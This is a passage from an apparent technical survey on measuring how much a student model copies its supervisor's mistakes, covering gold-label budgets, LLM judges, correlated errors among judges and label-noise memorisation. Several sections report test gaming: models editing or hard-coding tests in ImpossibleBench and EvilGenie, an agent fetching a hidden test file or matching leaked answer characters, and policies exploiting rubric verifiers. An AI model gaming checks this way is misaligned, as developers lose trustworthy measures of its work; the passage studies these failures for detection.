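
The developer can find the 160 disagreements without any gold labels and then have only those labelled. This also works when there are more than two possible answers, because a disagreement in which both answers are wrong also scores 0.

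Labelling a sample of the questions on which the student and supervisor disagree is often enough to measure the student's gain in accuracy. If they disagree on 16% of a large pool of unlabelled questions, and in a labelled sample of those disagreements the student is right 75% of the time and the supervisor 25%, the gain is 0.16 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 8 points. Fifty labelled disagreements give this estimate a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. Matching that precision with randomly chosen questions would take 400 labels.

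The same shortcut works for both the numerator and the denominator of PGR. Each is a difference in accuracy, so it depends only on the questions where the two sets of answers differ. The denominator compares the gold-trained model with the supervisor, whose answers differ on 180 of the thousand questions. Adding the questions where the student and supervisor differ brings the total to at most 340. Labelling these is enough to calculate PGR exactly, not counting the labels used to train the gold-trained model.

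A developer who labels only the disagreements can learn that the student is better than its supervisor, but not what the student's error imitation rate is. The 160 labels show that the student corrected 120 mistakes. Any mistakes it copied are among the 840 answers it shares with the supervisor, which remain unlabelled. The rate is 0 if all of those answers are right, and 840/960, or 87.5%, if they are all wrong.

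### How many labels are enough

Suppose the developer labels 250 questions at random. A supervisor that is right 80% of the time will have made about 50 mistakes among them, and only those 50 count towards the error imitation rate. If the student repeated 40% of them, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.14

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 supervisor mistakes, and so about 1,850 labels. If the supervisor were right 95% of the time, it would take about 7,400, because its mistakes would be harder to find.

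Sampling agreements and disagreements separately helps somewhat. In this example, the best split of the same 250 labels is about 210 agreements and 40 disagreements, which reduces the margin from 14 points to 11. For measuring the accuracy gain, however, it is best to label only disagreements.

A developer usually wants to know the excess over the gold-trained baseline, which is 15 points in the example. With 50 supervisor mistakes, the margin of error on this excess is between 10 and 18 points, depending on how much the two models' errors overlap. A test of 250 questions might therefore miss the copying.

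Random samples also often miss rare problems. If a systematic error affects one input in a thousand, a random sample of 250 labelled inputs has a 78% chance of containing no examples of it.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* calculates how many gold labels two decisions require. The first is whether a student trained on a supervisor's labels will be more accurate than the supervisor. No method can determine this with certainty without gold labels because, as with the RLVR logs, the developer can see the same evidence whether training on those labels helps or hurts.

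The number of gold labels needed grows with the noise in the labels and with the inverse square of the gain, so a gain half as large requires four times as many labels. Checking several supervisors at once may require more labels, depending on how much the comparisons have in common. The paper simulated 2 to 256 comparisons and counted the labels needed to get all of them right 90% of the time. When the comparisons were duplicates of each other, about 100 to 110 labels were enough, however many comparisons there were. When they were independent, the number needed rose from 175 labels for 2 comparisons to 749 for 256.

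The second decision is how to weight several supervisors whose labels a student will learn from. The expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is roughly σ²d/n, where σ² is the label noise, n is the number of gold labels and d is the number of independent unknowns that separate the candidates. d is at most the number of supervisors minus one, and it doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation. Weighting ten supervisors can therefore require up to nine times as many gold labels as weighting two, for the same expected loss.

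All these results are for linear students with squared-error loss, and the simulations use synthetic data. The dependence on the size of the gain follows from standard statistics and should hold more widely, but the specific counts should not be used as budgets for a language model.

### Combining a few gold labels with many from a judge

A language model can grade thousands of answers for the price of a few expert labels, but it makes mistakes of its own. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the trade-off: a small set with human labels gives a noisy estimate, and a large set with only the judge's labels gives a biased one. *Prediction-powered inference* combines them by using the small set to measure the judge's average bias and subtracting it from the result on the large set:

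estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (gold − judge) on the small set

Suppose a student model gets 220 of 250 answers right according to the gold labels, or 88%. The judge approves those 220 and ten wrong answers, or 92%, so it overstates accuracy by 4 points. On 10,000 further answers it approves 91%, which gives a corrected estimate of 91 − 4 = 87%. The margin of error is about 2.5 points, compared with 4 points for the 250 gold labels alone. Matching that 2.5-point margin without the judge would have taken about 650 gold labels.

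The saving comes from the judge's accuracy. If the judge had misjudged 12% of the answers, which is about the student's own error rate, the corrected estimate would have been slightly less precise than an estimate from the gold labels alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refinement called power tuning, which avoids this by giving a poor judge less weight.

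Real judges can be inaccurate enough for this to matter. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers matched human preferences 68.34% of the time. For an evenly balanced choice between two answers, the best weight for such a judge is about 0.37, which makes 250 human labels as informative as about 290 without the judge. The paper's method trains a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, and uses the judge's labels selectively.

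The correction stays valid even when the judge shares the supervisor's misconceptions, provided that the gold labels do not. But it applies only to the student and the kind of question on which the developer measured the judge's bias. After further training, the student may have learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepts, so the developer needs new gold labels. Most versions of the method also assume that earlier results did not affect which questions the developer labelled next, though *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends it to some cases where they did.

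### Planting errors on purpose

A developer who inserts a mistake knows the right answer without asking an expert. In the experiment with the shortened lists, any increase in the students' error rate had to come from the teacher, so Li and colleagues did not need a gold-trained baseline to allow for shared difficulty.

The drawback is that planted errors may spread differently from natural ones. In the main experiment, reverse KL kept the planted error out of the students. But in a mathematics run with about 57 times the training budget, Li and colleagues found that the student picked up phrases the teacher used naturally and the student had never produced before. A student's failure to copy a planted error is therefore weak evidence about whether it has copied the supervisor's other habits.

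Developers can also plant mistakes in the test itself. ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests for programming tasks so that no correct solution can pass. Some tasks have one expected value changed, and others have an added check that contradicts an existing one (*It's Just a Small Weapon*, 2026). A model that passes must have followed the tests where they conflict with the specification. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses a small version with 20 Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one wrong one. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model edits the test file or if its final program passes the wrong test after the original file is restored.

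These tests have faults of their own:

- The alteration can break the test file. *It's Just a Small Weapon* excluded 54 of 348 tasks with a changed value and 66 of 348 with a contradictory check, for example because the altered file no longer compiled.
- Some flagged behaviour may be harmless. *EvilGenie* (2025) notes that many of the flagged models had corrected the faulty test, which broke their instructions but is arguably what a user would want.
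- A model may cheat only when the tests are right. *EvilGenie* found more cheating on solvable problems than ImpossibleBench had found on impossible ones, and suggests that models are more willing to hard-code a correct answer than an incorrect one.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends treating a pass on a planted item as a reason to investigate, since coincidence or an unrelated bug can also cause a pass. It advises developers to measure how many real failures the planted items catch and how many false alarms they raise, and to report both separately from accuracy.

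A more common safeguard in programming is to hold back some correct tests and run them only at the end. This catches programs that hard-code the visible cases. But *EvilGenie* found wrong solutions that also passed the held-back tests, so passing more tests of the same kind can't replace a gold label.

### Using gold labels to correct training

Besides measuring the student with gold labels, Moya and colleagues use them during training to supply the information about correctness that the training log lacks. They call this method *projected audit correction*, where an audit means obtaining the gold label for an answer that the verifier has accepted.

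At each step, the method audits every accepted answer with a fixed probability, say one in four. From the errors it finds, it estimates h, the direction in which the weights would have to move to make accepted errors more common. Each error counts four times, to stand in for those that went unaudited. Moving the weights against h would reduce accepted errors, but it might also reduce correct answers, because the same weights produce both. The method therefore removes the part of h that lies along g, the direction that raises the verifier's reward:

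v = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g

It then takes the usual training step and also moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite to v. To a first approximation, moving against v leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, so if it lowers the rate of accepted errors, it raises the rate of correct answers by the same amount.

In a test on the digit-conversion task, where ordinary reinforcement learning had left only 2.2% of answers correct, auditing every accepted answer raised the final figure to 97.2%. Auditing a quarter of them gave 95.2% and reduced the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72.

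The audits contributed more to this than the projection did. Moving directly against h, without removing anything, gave 98.4% correct with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter of the audits. The projected version improved faster. After five of the 20 rounds with full auditing, it answered 85.0% of the tracking questions correctly, compared with 65.6% for the version without projection.

Only 72 labels were enough partly because the model had already learned to copy the misleading hint in each prompt, so almost any handful of audits would have exposed the problem. The labels were also exact, because a program could compute the right answer. When errors are rare or varied, few audits will find one, and each error found carries a large weight, which makes the estimate of h noisy. Labels that have steered training in this way can no longer serve as a trusted test, so the developer needs others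 for the final measurement.

### Leaked answers

A trusted test set loses its value if the student has seen the answers. The student then appears to correct its supervisor's mistakes when it is only remembering the answers, which lowers the measured error imitation rate and raises the PGR.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their students may have seen similar questions in pretraining. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise models pretrained on unlabelled images. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of test images. One student reached 64.2%, and the same model trained on gold labels reached 74.9%, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap (its PGR). Students can therefore beat their supervisors without having seen labels in pretraining, but this does not show how much exposure to similar questions contributed to the language results.

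Models that can use tools may also find the answers during the test. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a model that downloaded the original version of the test file it was supposed to write. In another case, a user had revealed the first six characters of the answer, and the model adjusted its output to match them. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends hiding random strings in places where a model has no reason to look. If one appears in the model's output, the model has reached restricted material and its score should not count. Developers can put similar strings in test data to check later whether a model trained on it.

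### Wrong gold labels

Experts also make mistakes, and even a low error rate distorts the measurement of copying. Suppose 5% of the gold labels in the thousand-question example are wrong at random. The supervisor would then appear to make 230 mistakes, of which 190 are real. On the other 40 questions, the supervisor was right and the gold label was wrong. Student B also answered nearly all of those 40 correctly, so it seems to be repeating the supervisor's mistakes, and its measured error imitation rate rises from 40% to about 50%.

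The gold-trained baseline also rises, from 25% to about 37%, so the excess falls only from 15 points to 12. This is another reason to report the excess rather than the raw rate. Errors in the gold labels matter more as supervisors improve. If the supervisor and the gold labels were each right 95% of the time, half of the supervisor's apparent mistakes would be the expert's mistakes.

Misconceptions that the expert shares with the supervisor are harder to detect than random errors in the gold labels, because they make copied mistakes count as correct answers. Suppose the expert agrees with the supervisor on 40 of the 80 mistakes that student B repeats, and makes no other errors. B's accuracy then appears to be 92% instead of 88%, and its error imitation rate 25% instead of 40%. A second expert who rechecks the questions on which the student and supervisor both contradict the gold label would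 catch many random errors, but none of the shared ones. To find those, the second expert must also check a sample of the questions on which the student, supervisor and first expert all agree, and should have different training from the first expert or use a different method.

### Tasks that no expert can label

For some tasks, no one can supply gold labels. Researchers can instead experiment on tasks that have them. Burns and colleagues trained a model on a weaker supervisor's labels and used the real labels only to check the result. They suggest a more realistic version in which schoolchildren supervise a strong model on questions that adults can check. Such experiments can show which training methods tend to produce copying, but they cannot show that a particular student model has learned a task beyond its supervisors' ability.

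Another response is to label only the easier questions and assume that the result carries over to the harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings. They fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, with rating cut-offs between 800 and 1,300, and the models improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2,000, the models did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. A trusted test set of easy puzzles would have shown a clear improvement without revealing that it didn't extend to the hard ones.

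## Disagreement among several judges or references

When nobody can supply gold labels, a developer can still put the same questions to several judges and compare their answers. The judges may be people, models or programs. Wherever two of them give different answers to a yes/no question, exactly one is wrong, so

error rate of judge 1 + error rate of judge 2 = share of questions they answer differently + 2 × share they both get wrong

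The developer can observe the first term on the right but not the second. If two judges differ on 16% of questions, their error rates add up to at least 16%, so at least one of them is wrong on 8% or more. The same minimum applies when there are more than two possible answers, as long as only one is correct.

Student B and its supervisor differ on 16% of the thousand questions. At least one of them is wrong each time they differ, so their error rates must add up to at least 16%. The actual rates, 12% and 20%, add up to twice that because the two share 80 mistakes, which count in both rates but cause no disagreement. Student A always gives its supervisor's answer, so the minimum is zero, although both are wrong on 20% of questions. Comparing a student with its own supervisor therefore reveals least about their errors when the student has copied everything.

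### Alarms that need no answer key

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to tests with several possible answers. The developer sets a standard, for example that every judge must be right on more than half of the items of each kind. The alarm sounds if no possible answer key would let all the judges meet that standard.

The check is a linear programme in whole numbers. Its unknowns are the number of items of each kind in the answer key and, for each judge, how many items of each kind received each answer. The constraints are bookkeeping:

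- No count can be negative.
- A judge's answers to the items of one kind must add up to the number of such items in the key.
- The number of times a judge gave each answer must match what the developer observed.

The program tries every possible combination of counts for the answers in the answer key and looks for a solution that meets the standard. For 25 items with three possible answers, there are 351 combinations.

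Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 comparisons of chatbot answers from a benchmark called MT-Bench, where a grader picks the first answer, the second answer or a tie. GPT-4 picked the first answer 4 times, the second 18 times and a tie 3 times. The benchmark's authors picked them 5, 10 and 10 times. Suppose each grader must be right on more than two-thirds of the items of each kind. GPT-4 called only three ties, so at most four items can be true ties. It picked the first answer four times, so the first answer can be correct on at most five items. The authors picked the second answer ten times, so the second answer can be correct on at most 14. These limits add up to only 23 of the 25 items, so no answer key lets both graders meet the requirement, which triggers the alarm.

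Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, reports that these counts set off the alarm at any threshold above 46%. That figure is too low, because both graders can be right on at least two-thirds of each kind of item if the first answer is correct on 6 items, the second is correct on 15, and 4 are ties. The graders' item-by-item choices also allow this, so an alarm at 50% would be unjustified.

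A correctly programmed alarm has no false positives. It goes off only when it can't find an answer key under which every judge meets the standard. The true key is among those it tries, so if every judge did meet the standard, the search would succeed. This holds only if a correct key exists, which is doubtful for matters of taste. The human experts in MT-Bench agreed with each other only about 80% of the time.

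The alarm cannot show which judge is at fault or how serious the fault is. Both graders did poorly against the experts' majority choices. GPT-4 was right on one of seven ties, and the authors were right on one of the four items where the first answer was better. The alarm also does not go off when the judges make the same mistakes. The version that uses only totals misses some disagreements too, since two judges can give each answer equally often without agreeing on any item. Comparing their answers item by item would catch this.

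*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) suggests that a developer who doubts an existing answer key can test it in the same way, by treating it as one more judge. An alarm then means that the key or at least one of the judges does not meet the required standard.

### How often models make the same mistake

How much weight to give agreement among judges depends on how often they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when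 they came from different companies.

These figures show that agreement is weak evidence of correctness, but they do not measure copying, because test writers choose tempting wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong. A judge no better than the supervisor could therefore mark a student down for correcting the supervisor's mistakes.

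A majority vote can still be wrong when models share the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often failed to pick its answer. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the models whose answers were most alike tended to be similar in ability, not from the same company. The test itself caused some of these shared failures, because some of the hardest questions relied on a document that the models did not receive or on a court ruling too recent for their training data.

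Even a unanimous panel can be wrong fairly often. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7 to 14% of the panel's shortfall. Because people often disagreed about these items, some of the shared mistakes may be defensible readings. But the panel also trailed its best member on two other datasets, by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

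### How many judges a panel is worth

The *effective number of judges* summarises how much information is lost when judges share errors:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

If the errors of N judges have an average correlation of r, the judges are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent judges. The correlation is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same questions. Fifteen judges with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 15/8, or about 1.9, independent judges, and adding more never raises that number above 1/r, which is 2. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, of which the last four added 0.2. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the gold labels.

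Asking the same model many times helps even less. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) took up to 30 independent samples from each of 13 open models. As the samples increase, the vote settles on the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is right. On grade-school mathematics problems, where most models answered before reasoning, a single sample was right 34% of the time. Voting was hardly more accurate, even though at least one of the 30 samples was right 54% of the time.

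Recent models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known preferences. Each model was right on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

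Mixing strong and weak models did make a panel's errors more independent. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Weak judges can add independent evidence and still make the vote less accurate, because they also add mistakes of their own.

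An average correlation can also hide errors concentrated in part of a panel. To simulate a failure confined to judges with a strong position bias, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where those judges had backed the response originally marked as worse. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority vote had become less reliable.

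Shared errors also mislead methods that estimate accuracy from agreement alone. If three judges of yes/no questions err independently, and equally often on both answers, their agreement rates are enough to work out how accurate each one is:

agreement of two judges = (1 + c₁c₂)/2, where c = 2 × accuracy − 1

Suppose a developer applies this method to student B, its supervisor and a reference judge that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs. The student and supervisor agree on 84% of questions, the supervisor and reference on 74%, and the student and reference on 80.4%. Solving the three equations gives accuracies of 96% for the student, 87% for the supervisor and 83% for the reference. The real figures are 88%, 80% and 90%, so the method ranks the best judge last because the other two share mistakes.

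### A measure of similarity between models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. They call the measure CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is

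c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)m

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). CAPA is 0 for models that agree only as often as independent models of their accuracy would, and 1 for models that always agree with full confidence.

Treating every answer as certain gives these values for the thousand questions:

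| Compared with the supervisor | Accuracy | Agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 80% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Student B | 88% | 84% | 0.41 |
| Student C | 88% | 92% | 0.71 |
| Gold-trained model | 92% | 82% | 0.27 |

CAPA separates students B and C, which have the same accuracy and PGR. The gold-trained model scores 0.27 without copying anything, so CAPA needs that model as a baseline, just as the error imitation rate does. CAPA also requires gold labels to calculate the accuracies.

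Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks (an average correlation of 0.84). Models similar to the judge also tend to be more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions. Training on a supervisor's labels can make a student more like its supervisor, so a judge from the supervisor's family is a poor choice for detecting copying.

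They also trained three larger student models on labels from four smaller supervisors, across 15 language tasks. Students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors before training (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement). Much of this correlation reflected the accuracy gap between student and supervisor, and controlling for that gap reduced it to −0.35. One explanation for the remainder is that students can learn more from a supervisor with different strengths. On questions where the supervisor was right and a student trained on gold labels was wrong, students trained on the supervisor's labels were right 42% of the time.

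### Ensembles of reward models

Developers used disagreement to protect training from bad rewards before they used panels of language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and combines their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty that grows with the variance among the scores. If three reward models give a response 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.63 and the lowest score is 0.2. Using the lowest score prevents the student from exploiting an error as long as at least one reward model does not overrate the response.

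If every reward model in an ensemble overrates the same response, their scores agree, and methods that rely on disagreement don't help. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and describes several cases they did not prevent. Reward models built from the same pretrained model differ only in their fine-tuning, so they can share the pretrained model's mistakes. Ensembles also take extra memory and computing time, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out, which is one reason to use a single model's activations instead to estimate how far its scores can be trusted.

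### A panel outside the training loop

A panel of judges can also serve as a reference that the student never trains against. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and a verifier model decided which criteria the answer met. During evaluation, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers against the same rubrics.

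Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected. With a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Results on a separate medical benchmark supported the panel's verdict. The student trained with the weak verifier scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

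Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion makes the measure cautious, but it does not make the panel's verdicts gold labels. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the weak and strong verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, in nearly the same proportions. The panel may make some of these mistakes too.

Asking the judges a different question revealed a problem that the rubric had hidden. On the medical run with the strong verifier, the three panel members preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, so the trained model could score well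 by adding material.

Each panel judgement takes three calls to leading models, so the researchers also looked for a cheaper signal. They sampled answers from the student with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much removing the rubric lowered the probability of those answers. In every run, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler reference, a single stronger judge from another model family, which grades the student every 20 steps. The paper tracks how far the training judge's scores exceed the stronger judge's, and what share of the criteria the training judge credits but the stronger judge does not.

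### Choosing references whose errors differ

A reference can detect copying only if it disagrees with the student and supervisor where both are wrong. Student B and its supervisor give the same answer to 840 questions, and 80 of those answers are wrong. A reference that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, would disagree with 72 of the wrong answers and 76 of the correct ones. The developer could then find 72 of the 80 copied or shared mistakes by obtaining gold labels for those 148 questions instead of all 840. If the reference repeated 60% of the supervisor's mistakes, it would disagree with only 32 of the 80.

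Which company made a model is a poor guide to whether it will share the supervisor's errors. It is more useful to know whether the model learned from the supervisor's outputs, started from the same pretrained model or trained on the same labels. *RoPoLL* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.71 between judges on a dataset labelled by GPT-4, compared with 0.49 on two datasets with human judgements. The paper suggests that judges trained on similar material converge on similar scores.

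Checking with a different method can help more than adding another model as a judge. The panel in the medical experiment changed its verdict when it stopped using the rubric. Running a program gives evidence that doesn't depend on whether its code looks right to a reader. A developer can also substitute a proposed solution back into an equation, or check a legal citation against the statute. These checks can also miss errors.

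Human annotators are another option. On the items Kohli used, their effective number was 4.0 to 5.8, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. If people supplied the training labels, the new annotators should have a different background.

A small set of gold labels can show which reference is best. Hossain and colleagues recommend using one to measure both the judges' accuracy and the mistakes they share. The most relevant figure for detecting copying is the share of the supervisor's known mistakes that each candidate reference repeats. A reference that is right only 85% of the time, but whose errors are unrelated to the supervisor's, would expose 68 of student B's 80 shared mistakes. That is more than twice as many as the 90% reference that repeats 60% of those mistakes. However, it would also raise more false alarms, disagreeing with 114 correct answers.

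## The order in which a model learns right and wrong labels

A developer with no gold labels and no independent judge can still use the training run to look for wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn the rule behind most of their labels before they memorise the exceptions, so if a student matches a label only late in training, that is some evidence that the label is wrong.

The usual loss curve doesn't show whether a model learns right labels before wrong ones, because it averages the loss over all examples. An average loss of 0.5 could mean a loss of 0.5 on every example, or 0.05 on 800 examples out of 1,000 and 2.3 on the other 200. In the second case the 200 are worth checking, but a developer can find them only by recording the loss on each example, preferably several times during training.

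### Right labels first, exceptions later

Arpit and colleagues described this early-learning effect in 2017. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured it in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a small multilayer perceptron on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset after randomly changing 20 to 80% of the labels to other digits. Each run lasted 200 epochs, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

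| Wrong labels | Mislabelled images given their true digit at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Final accuracy on the training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 99.2% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 97.9% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 96.3% |

At epoch 5, the network gave the true digit for 83 to 96% of the mislabelled images and matched the wrong label on at most 3%. Accuracy on test images peaked between epochs 3 and 6. The network took 18 to 23 epochs to memorise half of the wrong labels, and had memorised almost all of them by the end of training. When 40% of the labels were wrong, the network matched 59% of the training labels at epoch 5 and 99% at epoch 200, while its test accuracy fell about 30 points from its peak.

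Memorising a random error is different from copying a supervisor. Baygorrea and Gomes also drew new wrong labels for the test images, and the network's predictions carried almost no information about them, as expected when errors have no pattern. Memorisation made the network worse on new images but did not make it repeat the mistakes its supervisor would have made on them.

### Why the rule usually comes first

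In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain the effect for a large student that learns from a smaller teacher. Both are two-layer networks in which training changes only the output weights. The student's training then splits into independent components. After time t, in suitable units, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a component with strength λ. At t = 5, it has learned 99% of a component with λ = 1 but only 5% of one with λ = 0.01.

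In a set-up where the true rule lies in the strong components and the teacher's small size adds spurious noise in the weak ones, a student that stops training in time learns the rule and leaves out most of the noise. If training continues to convergence, the student mimics the teacher and has the same error. Even with the best stopping time, the student's error cannot fall below roughly the square of the teacher's, so a very poor teacher cannot produce an excellent student.

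*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a student that also learns its own features. Each input contains an easy feature, a hard feature or both, along with irrelevant noise. The weak supervisor can use only the easy feature, so it correctly labels nearly all inputs that contain it and guesses on the rest. Inputs with both features therefore almost always have correct labels, and the student can learn the hard feature from them. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student reaches a point early in training where it agrees with every correct label in its training set and disagrees with every wrong one.

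They do not prove what happens after that point, but in their simulations accuracy then fell, often to about the supervisor's level. They suggest that the flipped labels come to dominate the updates. Suppose the student gives the true answer log-odds of 3. A correct label then contributes to the update with a weight of 0.05 and a flipped label with a weight of 0.95, so one flipped label has about the same effect as 20 correct ones. The evidence from real images is weaker. On altered MNIST digits, as the training set grew, the student's average gain over its supervisor rose to 2.4 points and then shrank, but these differences were similar in size to the variation between runs.

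Both theories apply only if the student learns the supervisor's mistakes slowly or sees them contradicted. If a supervisor consistently misread the hard feature, the student would learn the same misreading from the inputs with both features.

### An exception in arithmetic

A model can also learn the wrong labels first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They replaced some of the answers with random wrong ones and used full-batch training, in which every update draws on the whole training set. With several optimisers, the networks matched the wrong labels sooner than the right ones, and the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

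Their explanation compares how much one update helps each group. Let g_c be the sum of the loss gradients over the n_c correctly labelled examples, and g_w the sum over the n_w wrongly labelled ones. For a small step, the loss falls in proportion to

progress per correct example = (‖g_c‖² + g_c·g_w) / n_c

progress per wrong example = (‖g_w‖² + g_c·g_w) / n_w

Liu and Lu found that g_c·g_w, the dot product of the gradients from the correctly and wrongly labelled examples, was negative at the start of training, so the two gradients partly opposed each other. The model still made progress on both groups, and it made more progress per example on the wrong group. They attribute this to the wrong group being smaller, but size alone doesn't explain it, because ‖g_w‖² also shrinks when there are fewer wrong examples. If the gradients of different examples were unrelated, progress per example would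 be about equal in the two groups.

The task probably explains the rest. Two correct sums that share a number, such as 5 + 7 and 5 + 8, always have different answers, so whatever the network learns about "5" from one is wrong for the other. Random wrong labels for two such sums can be the same. Correct examples therefore interfere with each other early in training, and more so when there are more of them, which would fit the larger gap at low error rates.

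Liu and Lu also report the reversal on MNIST, but that result does not show memorisation. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the right ones after one epoch. A network that gives the true digit 2.86% of the time gives one of the nine other digits the remaining 97.14%, so it would match a randomly chosen wrong label about 10.8% of the time without having learned from it. By the second epoch it matched 46% of the right labels and 6% of the wrong ones, and 6% is again the rate expected by chance. Liu and Lu expect the reversal to weaken or disappear with small batches, because each batch contains different wrong labels.

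In the arithmetic task, the networks fitted their whole training set quickly but became accurate on new sums only much later, a delay known as grokking. A developer who stopped training before memorisation would therefore have stopped before the network could add. Memorisation also did not prevent the network from learning the rule. With 80% of the labels wrong, the unaltered network gave many wrong answers, but Liu and Lu recovered near-perfect test accuracy by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. Their method requires knowing that the solution to this task is periodic.

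### Using the order to find wrong labels

When a model learns right labels before wrong ones, the simplest way to find wrong labels is to rank the training examples by loss and treat those with the highest loss as suspect. Small-loss selection then trains only on the rest. In a well-known version called Co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each picks the low-loss examples that the other will learn from.

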